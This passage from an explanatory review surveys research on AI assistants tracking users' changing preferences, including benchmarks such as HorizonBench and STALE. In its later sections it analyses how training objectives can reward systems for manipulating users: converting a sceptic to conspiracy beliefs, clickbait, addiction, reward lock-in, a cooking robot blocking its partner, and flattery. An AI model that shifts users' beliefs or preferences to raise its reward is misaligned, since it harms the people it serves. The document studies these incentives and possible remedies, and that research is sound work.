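| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(The paper's text describes 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but its results table lists them as results before it.)

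In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, because its outdated notes misled it. In shopping, it did twice as well as the agent without memory, probably because choosing a product depends on several features, so the agent may still have found gaps to ask about.

After the change, the agents adapted mainly through corrections. Adding questions raised household success by only 0.5 points, within the margin of error, and shopping success by 3.4 points. Questions helped more during the learning phases, when they prevented mistakes that the agent without questions had to make before it could learn from them.

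The simulated users gave unusually helpful feedback. In the shopping tasks, a program checked every purchase and, if the choice was wrong, identified the feature that made it unacceptable. Real users may return the product without explaining why, or just keep it.

### Guarantees for assistance games

In the original assistance game, the person's preference stays fixed. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let it change every round. In each round, the person acts first and the assistant responds. The assistant then sees the shared reward, but not the reward another response would have produced.

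Imagine that she signals what she wants by pressing one of a few buttons. A joint policy specifies which button she presses for each preference and how the assistant responds to each button. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with that of the best single joint policy, chosen in hindsight for the whole sequence of preferences. If the sequence is fixed before the game starts, their algorithms guarantee an expected reward of at least

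$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) \times (\text{reward of the best joint policy}) \;-\; (\text{a term that grows roughly like } T^{3/4})$$

The fraction $1 - 1/e$ is about 63%. The loss per round from the second term shrinks towards zero because $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, that term grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

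The assistant's part of the method resembles the learner that allows for a switch. It can use Fixed-Share, a 1998 algorithm that shifts a little weight to every option in each round, so that no option becomes too unlikely to recover. The assistant runs one copy for each button, because the best response to that button can change while the person is still working out how to signal. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which few real users would do, so it is more useful for showing what is possible than for predicting what would happen with people like Daniel.

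When preferences can depend on earlier rounds, a user and an assistant may keep doing worse than the best fixed strategy in hindsight, however long they play. Suppose the user has one of three preferences each round and signals it with one of two buttons, and the pair earns a point if the assistant names the preference correctly. A fixed strategy that ignores the rarest preference and uses one button for each of the others would win at least two thirds of the rounds. Now suppose an opponent chooses each preference after seeing all past rounds. For each button, the assistant can give at most one answer with a probability above one half. With two buttons, the assistant therefore has at most an even chance of naming at least one of the three preferences, whichever button the user presses. If the opponent always chooses such a preference, the pair earns on average at least 2/3 − 1/2, or one sixth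 of a point, less per round than the best fixed strategy.

That loss is measured against the best policy's full score. If it is measured against 63% of that score instead, the same argument works only with at least five preferences and four buttons.

This is a worst case, because the opponent chooses preferences to defeat the pair. People whose tastes an assistant has shaped aren't trying to do that. Alice, for example, became easier to please once her assistant soothed her, and it could have earned a very high score with her. Still, the proof shows that no guarantee of this kind can cover every way preferences might respond to an assistant. The benchmark also becomes harder to interpret, because it scores other policies on the same sequence of preferences, even though a different assistant would have left Alice with different ones.

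## Whether current models notice that a preference has changed

Users often don't announce that a preference has changed. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in a 13-week survey. They describe a woman who likes to discuss philosophy with her assistant through Socratic questions. She then becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct frameworks, but never tells the assistant. Later she asks it whether it is better to be respected or liked.

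### Forgetting and failing to update

The assistant could get this wrong in two ways. It might have lost the early conversations, so it doesn't know she ever liked Socratic discussion and answers as it would answer anyone. Or it might remember them and reply with a series of questions. The second mistake is a belief-update failure, which means answering from an old preference when the history implies that it has changed. Better memory would prevent the first mistake but could make the second more likely.

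Many tests only record that an answer was wrong, so they don't show whether the model relied on the old preference or made some other mistake. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues include the old preference among the wrong answers, so they can count how often a model picks it.

### How HorizonBench works

Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so Li and colleagues simulate the users. For each user, their software generates six months of preferences and life events, and a language model writes conversations to match. A life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, in line with the survey. A short conversation then mentions the event without stating the new preferences, which later conversations sometimes reveal.

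The November 2026 version has 4,245 questions about 360 users. For each question, a model reads the user's whole history, which averages about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and chooses one of five replies to the user's latest message. One reply fits the current preference, and in most questions about changed preferences, another fits the old one.

One simulated user runs a traditional Asian restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she tells the assistant that she likes its stories and imagery. Her restaurant then has a fire, she wins a heritage award, and by late November her recorded preference has changed to step-by-step plans. On the night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps for the debate, while the reply that follows her old preference tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall at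 dawn.

### What the models chose

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average (95% interval 1.1 to 4.2). When they answered wrongly and the old preference was among the options, they picked it 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

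These effects are small. Models got about 75% of the questions on changed preferences wrong, so the extra 4.2 points amount to roughly three more outdated answers per hundred questions. They got only 27.9% right when preferences had not changed, so most of the difficulty comes from something other than the change.

The excess of outdated answers also comes almost entirely from one set of questions. Li and colleagues generated the data with three language models. On the questions from OpenAI's o3, which make up less than a quarter of the total, 38.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference. On the other two sets, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what chance would produce. The accuracy gap is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points in all three sets, so it is better evidence of a general problem.

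A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference, which typically left about 5,300 tokens. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change.

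| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so these models were not simply losing the evidence in a long text. Stating the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words.

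In this experiment, more than half of the wrong answers were the user's old preference. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference in 76 of its 146 wrong answers, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 47 of 84. When the user stated the change, 33 of those 76 answers and 27 of those 47 became correct. Belief-update failure therefore seems much more common here than the 29.2% figure suggests, at least for these two models.

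GPT-6 Astra still got about half of the questions wrong even when the user had stated the new preference. Some of the replies may be unclear, since the two models agreed with the answer key about 82% of the time when they read a single reply and named the preference it expressed. A model may also know a preference but fail to recognise the reply that fits it.

### Why retrieval and memory tools did not help

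Li and colleagues searched the history for the ten messages most relevant to each question and showed the model only those. Whether they chose messages by shared words, similarity of meaning or recency, the scores of all five models they tested dropped. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%.

The word search found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of the questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. The search fails because the conversation doesn't resemble the question. For example, a conversation about becoming a chief executive has little in common with a question about being respected or liked, and it never mentions Socratic discussion.

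Tools that write notes in advance have a different problem. Mem0, a widely used memory system, extracts facts during conversations, before anyone has asked the question. It might store "likes Socratic discussion" and "became chief executive". Both notes would be accurate, but the assistant would have no record that the second casts doubt on the first. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history.

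GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also did worse with their own notes than with the conversations, even though the researchers told them to record which preferences changed and why. A model that misses a change while reading can't record it, and note-taking loses other details.

### How far to trust the scores

Li and colleagues used a filter that makes the questions unusually hard. They showed each candidate question to five models without the history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Of 45,006 candidates, 9.4% passed. The filter removes questions that a model could answer from the options alone. It also explains how scores can fall below 20%, because a model that ignored the history and guessed as those five do would score close to zero. When the researchers kept every question that at least three of the five had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The 52.8% figure therefore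 doesn't estimate how often an assistant would suit a real person.

The users are simulated, and a language model generated the effect of each event on them. The correct answers therefore reflect a model's prediction of how, for example, becoming a chief executive changes someone. The conversations also cover a narrow range of what assistants do, since the generator draws about three quarters of them from emotional support, storytelling and romance.

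To check the answers, three people looked at 60 questions. They saw the old preference and what the user wrote in the life-event conversation, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 70%. This shows that people can usually guess the direction of a change, but not that they would have noticed one, because the preference had changed in all 60 questions and the researchers had already picked out the event. The 25 models averaged 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three people chose the intended answer, so ambiguity doesn't explain the low scores.

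The 25 models are also no longer the newest. Gemini 4 Argon did much better than GPT-6 Astra on the 200 questions, so the results probably don't carry over from one recent model to another.

### Four related tests

Researchers published several related tests in 2026. STALE (Chao and colleagues) covers facts about a user's life as well as preferences. Memora, introduced in *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues), covers up to three months of conversations. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues) tests preferences that build up gradually. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni), published in July, tests whether assistants act on the preferences they remember.

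| Test | How the user's situation changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | A life event implies a new preference | Best of 25 models: 52.8% |
| STALE | A later remark implies that an earlier one no longer holds | Best ordinary model: 55.2% |
| Memora | The user states the change | Recommendations over three months: 44–53 out of 100 for models, 34–46 for memory tools |
| PERMA | Preferences appear and become more detailed | Best multiple-choice score on tasks within one area of life: 88.2% |
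| *Know It, Act on It* | No change | The best systems act on at most two thirds of the preferences they remember |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because the tests ask different kinds of question and only HorizonBench uses its strict filter.

In one example from the **STALE** test, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should realise that the user can't cycle for now. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios like this and asked about each in three ways: a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a request that assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan.

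When the later remark concerned the same fact as the earlier one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92% of the time on the direct question, 71% on the ordinary request and 30% on the request that assumed the old fact. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, it scored 69%, 55% and 14%. These results support Li and colleagues' distinction and suggest that the model fails much more often when a user's request assumes the old fact.

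STALE also reports evidence that a memory tool can help. Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. When CUPMem saves new information, it revises the notes affected, marking each older note it checks as still valid, outdated or uncertain. The note-taking models in HorizonBench had no such procedure. But CUPMem's gains came mostly on direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, the kind HorizonBench uses, it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory tool. The two tests therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

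Other tools often found the new information but failed to use it. LightMem, the best existing tool, retrieved it for 77.5% of the direct questions, but more than half of its answers in those cases were still wrong. Of the outdated notes it looked up when the new information arrived, it flagged only 3.3% for updating.

**Memora.** Here the user states each change, so the system doesn't have to infer anything. Uddin and colleagues score an answer by the share $P$ of required current information it contains, and subtract a penalty for outdated information:

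$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; P - \frac{N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{new}} + N_{\text{old}}}\,(1 - A)\right)$$

$N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of current items the answer should reflect, $N_{\text{old}}$ is the number of outdated items it should avoid, and $A$ is the share of outdated items it avoids. If a film recommendation should reflect three current tastes and avoid one old one, an answer that reflects all four scores 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

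Systems kept returning to old preferences even when users stated that their preferences had changed. The researchers traced 16 of the 25 bad recommendations they examined from the best memory tool to outdated memories. In one case, the tool suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Preference changes hurt memory tools' performance more as histories lengthened from a week to three months.

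This complicates the HorizonBench result, where adding a single sentence corrected many answers. That sentence appeared in a text of a few thousand tokens, whereas Memora's three-month histories average almost 2,000 conversations per user. Clearly announcing a change may not help for long if the system stores the new preference next to the old one and later retrieves the old one. The memory tools all used GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model than most of those tested without tools, which may explain some of their lower scores.

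Models score much higher on PERMA, which fits the idea that adding to a preference is easier than replacing one. A user might first show an interest in wine tastings and later turn out to like them paired with cheese, and an assistant that remembers both remarks doesn't have to revise the first. But PERMA may also be easier because its histories are shorter, at about 34,000 tokens, and because some of the wrong options fail at the task itself, so a model can rule them out without knowing the user.

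Liu and colleagues also let the systems write their own replies to a simulated user. Systems with retrieval or memory tools satisfied the user with their first reply in 46–55% of tasks, and within two replies in 78–83%. When a task combined several areas of life, such as travel and food, first-reply success fell to 20–33%. One correction was often enough to fix an unsatisfactory first reply, and corrections also produced most of the improvement in the PAHF experiments.

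Chatbots can remember a preference and still fail to act on it. For example, a user asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions her peanut allergy. The chatbot can later tell her about the allergy if she asks, but when she wants a Thai dish, it suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. Feng and colleagues tested 1,000 preferences for this failure by asking about each one directly and then making a request it should influence. Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it remembered. On average, systems were worst at acting on health preferences, where mistakes matter most.

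This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra got half of the HorizonBench questions wrong after the user had stated the change. It also means that in some cases where a model seems not to have updated its belief, it may have updated the belief but failed to apply it.

Feng and colleagues' results on memory tools look very different from those of HorizonBench. Mem0 raised the share of remembered preferences that GPT-4o-mini acted on from 16.3% to 54.6%. The most likely explanation is that the preferences in their test never change. Extracting "allergic to peanuts" from a long email makes it easier to use, and the note stays true. In STALE, where later remarks undermine earlier ones, the same model scored 8.3% with Mem0 and 8.7% without it. These results suggest that current memory tools help models use preferences much more than revise them.

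### When to assume a change

An assistant can also infer a change that didn't happen. For example, many people would still enjoy Socratic discussion after becoming chief executive. In the survey behind HorizonBench, 17.5% of events counted as changing preferences, and these changed an average of 2.6 of the six linked preferences. Any one linked preference therefore changed this way in only about 8% of cases (leaving aside events that changed just one preference or all six). HorizonBench doesn't isolate this mistake, because a wrong answer about an unchanged preference could come from either a memory failure or a wrongly inferred change.

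Suppose, as in the report-length example, that the assistant gains 10 points for using the right style and loses 1 for asking. It should then keep the old style if the probability that she now prefers direct frameworks is below 10%, switch without asking if it is above 90%, and ask in between. The promotion alone puts the probability at around 8%, which is too low to justify asking. If she had also begun to cut Socratic discussions short, the probability might be 40%, and asking would score 3 points more on average than keeping the old style.

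Inferences about what a person can do are often safer than inferences about taste. Someone with a broken leg can't cycle to work, however much they like cycling. But factual inferences can also go too far. In another of STALE's examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland later mentions dry heat and a bark scorpion in their boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there, though they could be on holiday. Changing the user's home address on that evidence would be presumptuous, and silently changing tone after a divorce or a diagnosis could also be hurtful.

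An assistant can reduce the risk by acting on a guess without storing it as a fact. The restaurant owner's preference may have depended on context all along, if she wanted stories because she was heartbroken and a plan because she had a debate the next day. Giving her the three steps would be right either way, but deleting the note about stories would be a mistake if she went through another break-up in the spring.

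## How training can reward an assistant for changing its user

In HorizonBench and the related tests, events in the users' lives changed their preferences, and the models only had to detect the changes. An assistant in daily use can also cause such changes, even if nobody intends it to. If developers train an assistant to raise its user's satisfaction, and people are easier to satisfy in some states of mind, the assistant can raise its score by moving the user into one of those states.

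### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP. It is a Markov decision process in which the person can change, and it has five parts:

- the situations $S$ that can arise
- the cognitive states $\Theta$ that the person can be in, which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences
- the actions $A$ open to the system
- a transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state
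- a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state

The person's next state $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on the system's action $a_t$, so the system can change the person. Each reward function can also score any step, including steps when the person is in a different state.

The model doesn't specify which of the person's reward functions should be used to score a policy. This makes no difference if one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the case "normatively ambiguous".

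They define influence by comparison with a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. Under that policy, the person's cognitive states still change over time, and the model gives a probability to each possible sequence of them. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes these probabilities:

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

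An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect, whereas some earlier definitions count only influence that helps increase the reward. For example, if developers rewarded a system purely for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, the objective would create an influence incentive even though changing people did not increase the reward.

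### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his usual sceptical self. He scores the two actions differently in each state:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

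When Bob is sceptical, he wants the system never to show him this material, even if he later becomes a believer. When he believes, he wants to see it all the time, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose developers train the system to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Bob is a sceptic when the system shows him the first conspiracy theory, so it loses 100 points. He is a believer by the time he sees the later ones, so it gains 100 points for each.

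| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone. If it plans three or more steps ahead, the best policy is to convert him immediately and keep him converted.

Most people would object to that, but the same scores can also fit a more welcome kind of influence. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has been active and feels energetic, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the scores cannot allow nudging Diana and forbid converting Bob. An influence incentive is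 therefore a reason to examine a system more closely, but not proof that the influence would be harmful.

### What four objectives reward

Training has to use somebody's scores, and developers often make that choice without noticing, through the kind of feedback they collect. The table applies four objectives to sceptical Bob over three steps:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
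|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, each step scored by Bob as he is then | 30 | 100 |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$, every step scored by Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$, every step scored by Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the next step only | 10 | −100 |

**Real-time reward** scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually work this way, because they count clicks or other engagement from users in whatever state they are in at the time. This objective can favour influence that the person would reject in every state, although it seems fair to let people judge each moment as they live it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the system influences them,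 and at 25 and 20 afterwards. They prefer inaction by 5 points both before and after. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because the changed person gives both options higher scores.

The **final** objective scores a whole interaction from the state it leaves people in, as people do when they rate it afterwards. Hindsight often improves people's judgement, which is a reason to ask for ratings at the end. But this objective gives no weight to what people thought beforehand, so it rewards converting Bob even in a single step, with 100 points instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar to the final objective if each word counts as a step, and to the myopic objective if each reply does.

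Most recommender systems in use are **myopic**, meaning they choose the next item by its expected engagement and don't plan further ahead. Such a system doesn't change Bob if he starts as a sceptic. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using it, it keeps showing them to him, because the next one earns 100 points and stopping would lose 100.

Developers can also learn a reward function first and then keep this initial function fixed while training the system on it. This works well for a sceptic, because the system isn't rewarded for changing his mind, but it causes other problems.

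These matches between training methods and objectives are approximate. They assume that the system can tell which state a person is in, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that training covers enough different people. A real reward model blends ratings from many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues expect this blend to create incentives to influence users too, because optimising any fixed reward function can create them, but their argument is informal.

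### Reward lock-in

Suppose the developers recorded Bob's preferences while he believed in conspiracy theories. A system trained on those preferences would earn the most reward by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he came to doubt them for some unrelated reason, the system would earn the most reward by convincing him again, even though he would now score that at −100. This is called reward lock-in, where a system keeps a person's preferences as they were recorded when it was trained, or changes them back. The name comes from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could stop a whole society's values from changing.

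Training a chatbot on a user's initial preferences can cause harm even when those preferences aren't extreme. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it every few months on his current preferences may not help, because its encouragement may have kept them the same.

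They also describe lock-in using a variant of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. A person and a robot put onions into pots and deliver the soups. Each soup is worth 25 points, and the person gets a little extra from the jobs they enjoy. Doing a job makes them enjoy it more. After delivering one onion to a pot, a person who had cared only about delivering soups cares about both jobs equally.

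If the robot maximises such a person's initial preferences, it has a reason to keep them away from the onions. It might block their path when they are about to pick one up, even if that onion would have helped the team. If it instead maximises real-time reward, it gains by blocking the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. Every soup takes three onions and only one delivery, so onion lovers get 3 extra points per soup and delivery lovers get 1.

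### The poet who hates poetry

Optimizing an initial objective can also lead people to abandon the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he becomes a poet, he will come to hate it.

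The assistant does best by the initial objective if it encourages Derek to write for as long as it can, because the ambitious Derek scores every step of the poet's life highly. But once Derek lives that life, he scores each step at −10, so a hundred steps total about −1,000 by his own scores at the time. The assistant follows his original wishes throughout and ignores what he wants now. The −10 could be replaced with any lower number, so the assistant can succeed by the initial objective no matter how unhappy the person becomes.

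The real-time objective handled Bob worse, but it handles Derek better because his unhappiness lowers the score, so the assistant leaves him alone. Under the final objective, the best policy is, strangely, to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop, so that he ends up ambitious again and approves of all the time he spent as an unhappy poet.

One could defend the initial objective by saying that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and chose it anyway. People do sacrifice happiness for their art, and a friend might well encourage them. This defence is fairly good for the first push but weaker for the hundredth, when Derek has experienced the life he chose and wants to stop.

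### How far ahead the system plans

In Bob's case, influence became worthwhile at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for the real-time objective, covering cases with a finite number of situations, deterministic outcomes and two cognitive states, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$. The person starts in the old state, enters the new one only if the system takes a particular influencing action, and can never return to the old one.

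Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run, for a system that follows policy $\pi$ from situation $s$ with the person in state $\theta$. The theorem applies if some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\varepsilon$ satisfy

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) \;-\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{old}}} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

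Here $s_0$ is the starting situation, $s'$ is the situation just after the influencing action, and $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ is the set of all policies that never change the person. In words, the changed person can be more satisfied in the long run than the unchanged person could be. So with a long enough horizon, every policy that is best for the real-time objective changes the person.

In the proof, changing the person may lower reward a lot at first, but it then adds more than $\varepsilon$ extra reward per step on average, so over enough steps the gain exceeds any fixed initial loss. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the first step would lose 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later step would gain 90, so two later steps would more than make up the loss.

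Much smaller gains are enough to reward changing the user if the interaction lasts. Suppose an assistant loses 50 points by annoying Alice to talk her out of her health worries, but then scores 0.1 points higher on each later exchange. It makes up the loss after 500 exchanges. At ten exchanges a day, that takes 50 days, which is much longer than a single chat but short for an assistant that someone keeps for years.

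The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. It also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. For example, an assistant that permanently cured someone's fear of flying could meet the theorem's conditions.

### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

Developers could respond by training systems to maximize reward over only the next few steps. This prevents some influence on users entirely, because a system can't learn a plan that takes 20 steps if training never runs for more than 10. It also removes the incentive for some other influence, which lowers reward at first and raises it only after the steps that count.

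But a short horizon can also hide the later harm from influencing a user. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, illustrated here with made-up scores. Suppose a user who trusts a news service gives 3 points to a solid article and 5 to clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the user is disillusioned and gives only 1 point to anything. A system that maximizes only the next score picks the clickbait. Over ten visits, however, solid articles earn 30 points, while starting with clickbait earns 14 (5 for the first visit and 1 for each of the other nine). A longer horizon therefore removes the incentive to start with clickbait.

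Planning ten visits ahead eliminates clickbait only if the system makes a new ten-visit plan at every visit. It then never reaches the end of a plan, so it always shows the solid article. If the service ended after ten visits, the best plan would be nine solid articles followed by clickbait, for 32 points.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and its test was successful, according to Carroll and colleagues, who cite a 2019 talk by Chen. They add that a longer horizon could also create an incentive to get users addicted. Addicting a user takes many steps, so a system with a short horizon can't learn to do it, but one with a long horizon might.

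Some influence is profitable only at medium horizons. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time:

| Horizon | Total for influence | Total for doing nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −20 | 2 | Nothing |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 | Nothing |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 | Influence |
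| 15 steps | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 | Nothing |

A developer who tested this system at horizons of five and 16 steps would find no incentive to influence the user and could wrongly conclude that every horizon in between was safe. In real products, an assistant can influence users in many ways, each rewarded over its own range of horizons, so a horizon that removes the incentive for one kind of influence may leave it for another.

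### Hidden horizons

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that short-sighted training may keep a system from learning the value of influence, but that details of the training process can undo this. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the people or data it will later encounter.

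Carroll and colleagues later described one way this can happen. In 2016, YouTube picked each video by how long it expected the whole viewing session to last. The system chose one video at a time, so it looked myopic. But consider what happens when developers keep retraining such a system:

1. A model learns from past sessions how long people go on watching after each recommendation.
2. The system recommends whichever video has the longest predicted session.
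3. These recommendations produce new sessions, and the developers retrain the model on them.
4. The system uses the updated predictions, and the cycle repeats.

Each cycle improves the system's choices over the whole session. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one trained by reinforcement learning to plan the entire session. The metric therefore determines the system's effective horizon. A system that picks single items by their effect on whether users are still subscribed next month has an effective horizon of a month.

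This result depends on good predictions and on users who behave similarly from one cycle to the next. Real recommender systems also filter and reorder items to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken a system's ability to influence people. Even so, asking a development team whether its system plans ahead is not enough without also asking what the system predicts.

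### Simulated users and penalties for influence

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three co-authors simulated users whose preferences a recommender system couldn't observe. They trained a model to infer these preferences from each user's history, assuming Boltzmann-rational choices, and to learn how the preferences change. Developers can use such a model to estimate how a recommendation policy would shift users' preferences before deploying it. During training, they can penalise a policy if the predicted shifts differ too much from those under a baseline policy they consider safe. One baseline in the paper was random recommendations.

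Penalising distance from a baseline discourages welcome changes along with harmful ones. Someone who comes to love jazz through a music service has moved away from the baseline, perhaps further than someone who gradually starts watching angrier political videos. The method also needs data on how preferences change, which is harder to get for rare and serious changes than for ordinary ones. Simulated users change in the ways their designers chose, so the experiments are better evidence that one can measure and reduce induced shifts in principle than that deployed systems cause them. The 2024 paper still lists as an open question whether real recommender systems discover harmful long-term strategies.

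### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed another remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). An action can raise a system's score by more than one causal path. For example, a recipe can please Alice because it suits her tastes, and it can also change her tastes so that later recipes please her more. A path-specific objective counts the first effect and ignores the second.

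Training can score each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system's influence. Suppose Alice would have stayed worried about her health without the assistant. Burgers then score low whether or not the assistant soothes her, so it gains nothing by doing so. The same method protects Bob, who would have remained a sceptic, because three steps of conspiracy theories score −300.

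Unlike an initial objective, this one can follow natural changes, which avoids much of the lock-in problem. If Alice would have come to care less about her diet anyway, say because her health improved, the scores change to match.

The method doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant, he would keep dreaming of being a poet and never try it, so the method still counts his ambitious preferences, and the assistant pushes him into a life he will hate. The method also removes the system's reason to change people, but the system may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "stability" for cases where such side effects are fairly harmless. Carroll and colleagues report that their own simulated recommender system didn't appear to be stable, and that many real settings may not be either.

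A path-specific objective seems most useful when deliberate influence is the main danger and accidental drift is small or easy to monitor. Carroll and colleagues compare a closely related objective with three others designed to limit influence, all of which also have drawbacks.

### Are the examples too simple?

In the example, Bob has two states of mind and there are two possible actions. A sceptic could say that such an example shows only what its inventors put into it.

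Carroll and colleagues reply that the examples are existence proofs. Bob's case, however simple, is enough to refute the claim that maximising real-time satisfaction never rewards harmful influence. But the examples don't show how often real training rewards such influence, or by how much.

A supporter of the real-time objective might also accept the numbers and argue that Bob may be better off converted if, as a believer, he really gets 100 points from each conspiracy theory. This argument assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, so that one can subtract the sceptic's loss from the believer's gain. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense, and the way systems learn scores does little to make the two Bobs' points comparable.

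The model sets no limit on how far either version of Bob can move his scores. A sceptic who dreaded conversion might score it far below −100. But if sceptical Bob may lower his score to −10,000 to prevent his conversion, believing Bob may raise his own to 10,000 per step to secure it, and the sceptic can then go lower still.

The stronger reason for caution is the lack of data on real people. The model assumes that the person's possible states and the ways they change are known. For an actual user, developers would have to learn both from behaviour, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier. Clickbait and flattery by language models trained on user ratings both fit the model's predictions, but they also have simpler explanations that don't involve changed preferences. The model is therefore useful for finding out what an objective would reward, but a poor guide to how a particular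 product will affect its users.

### What counts as doing nothing?

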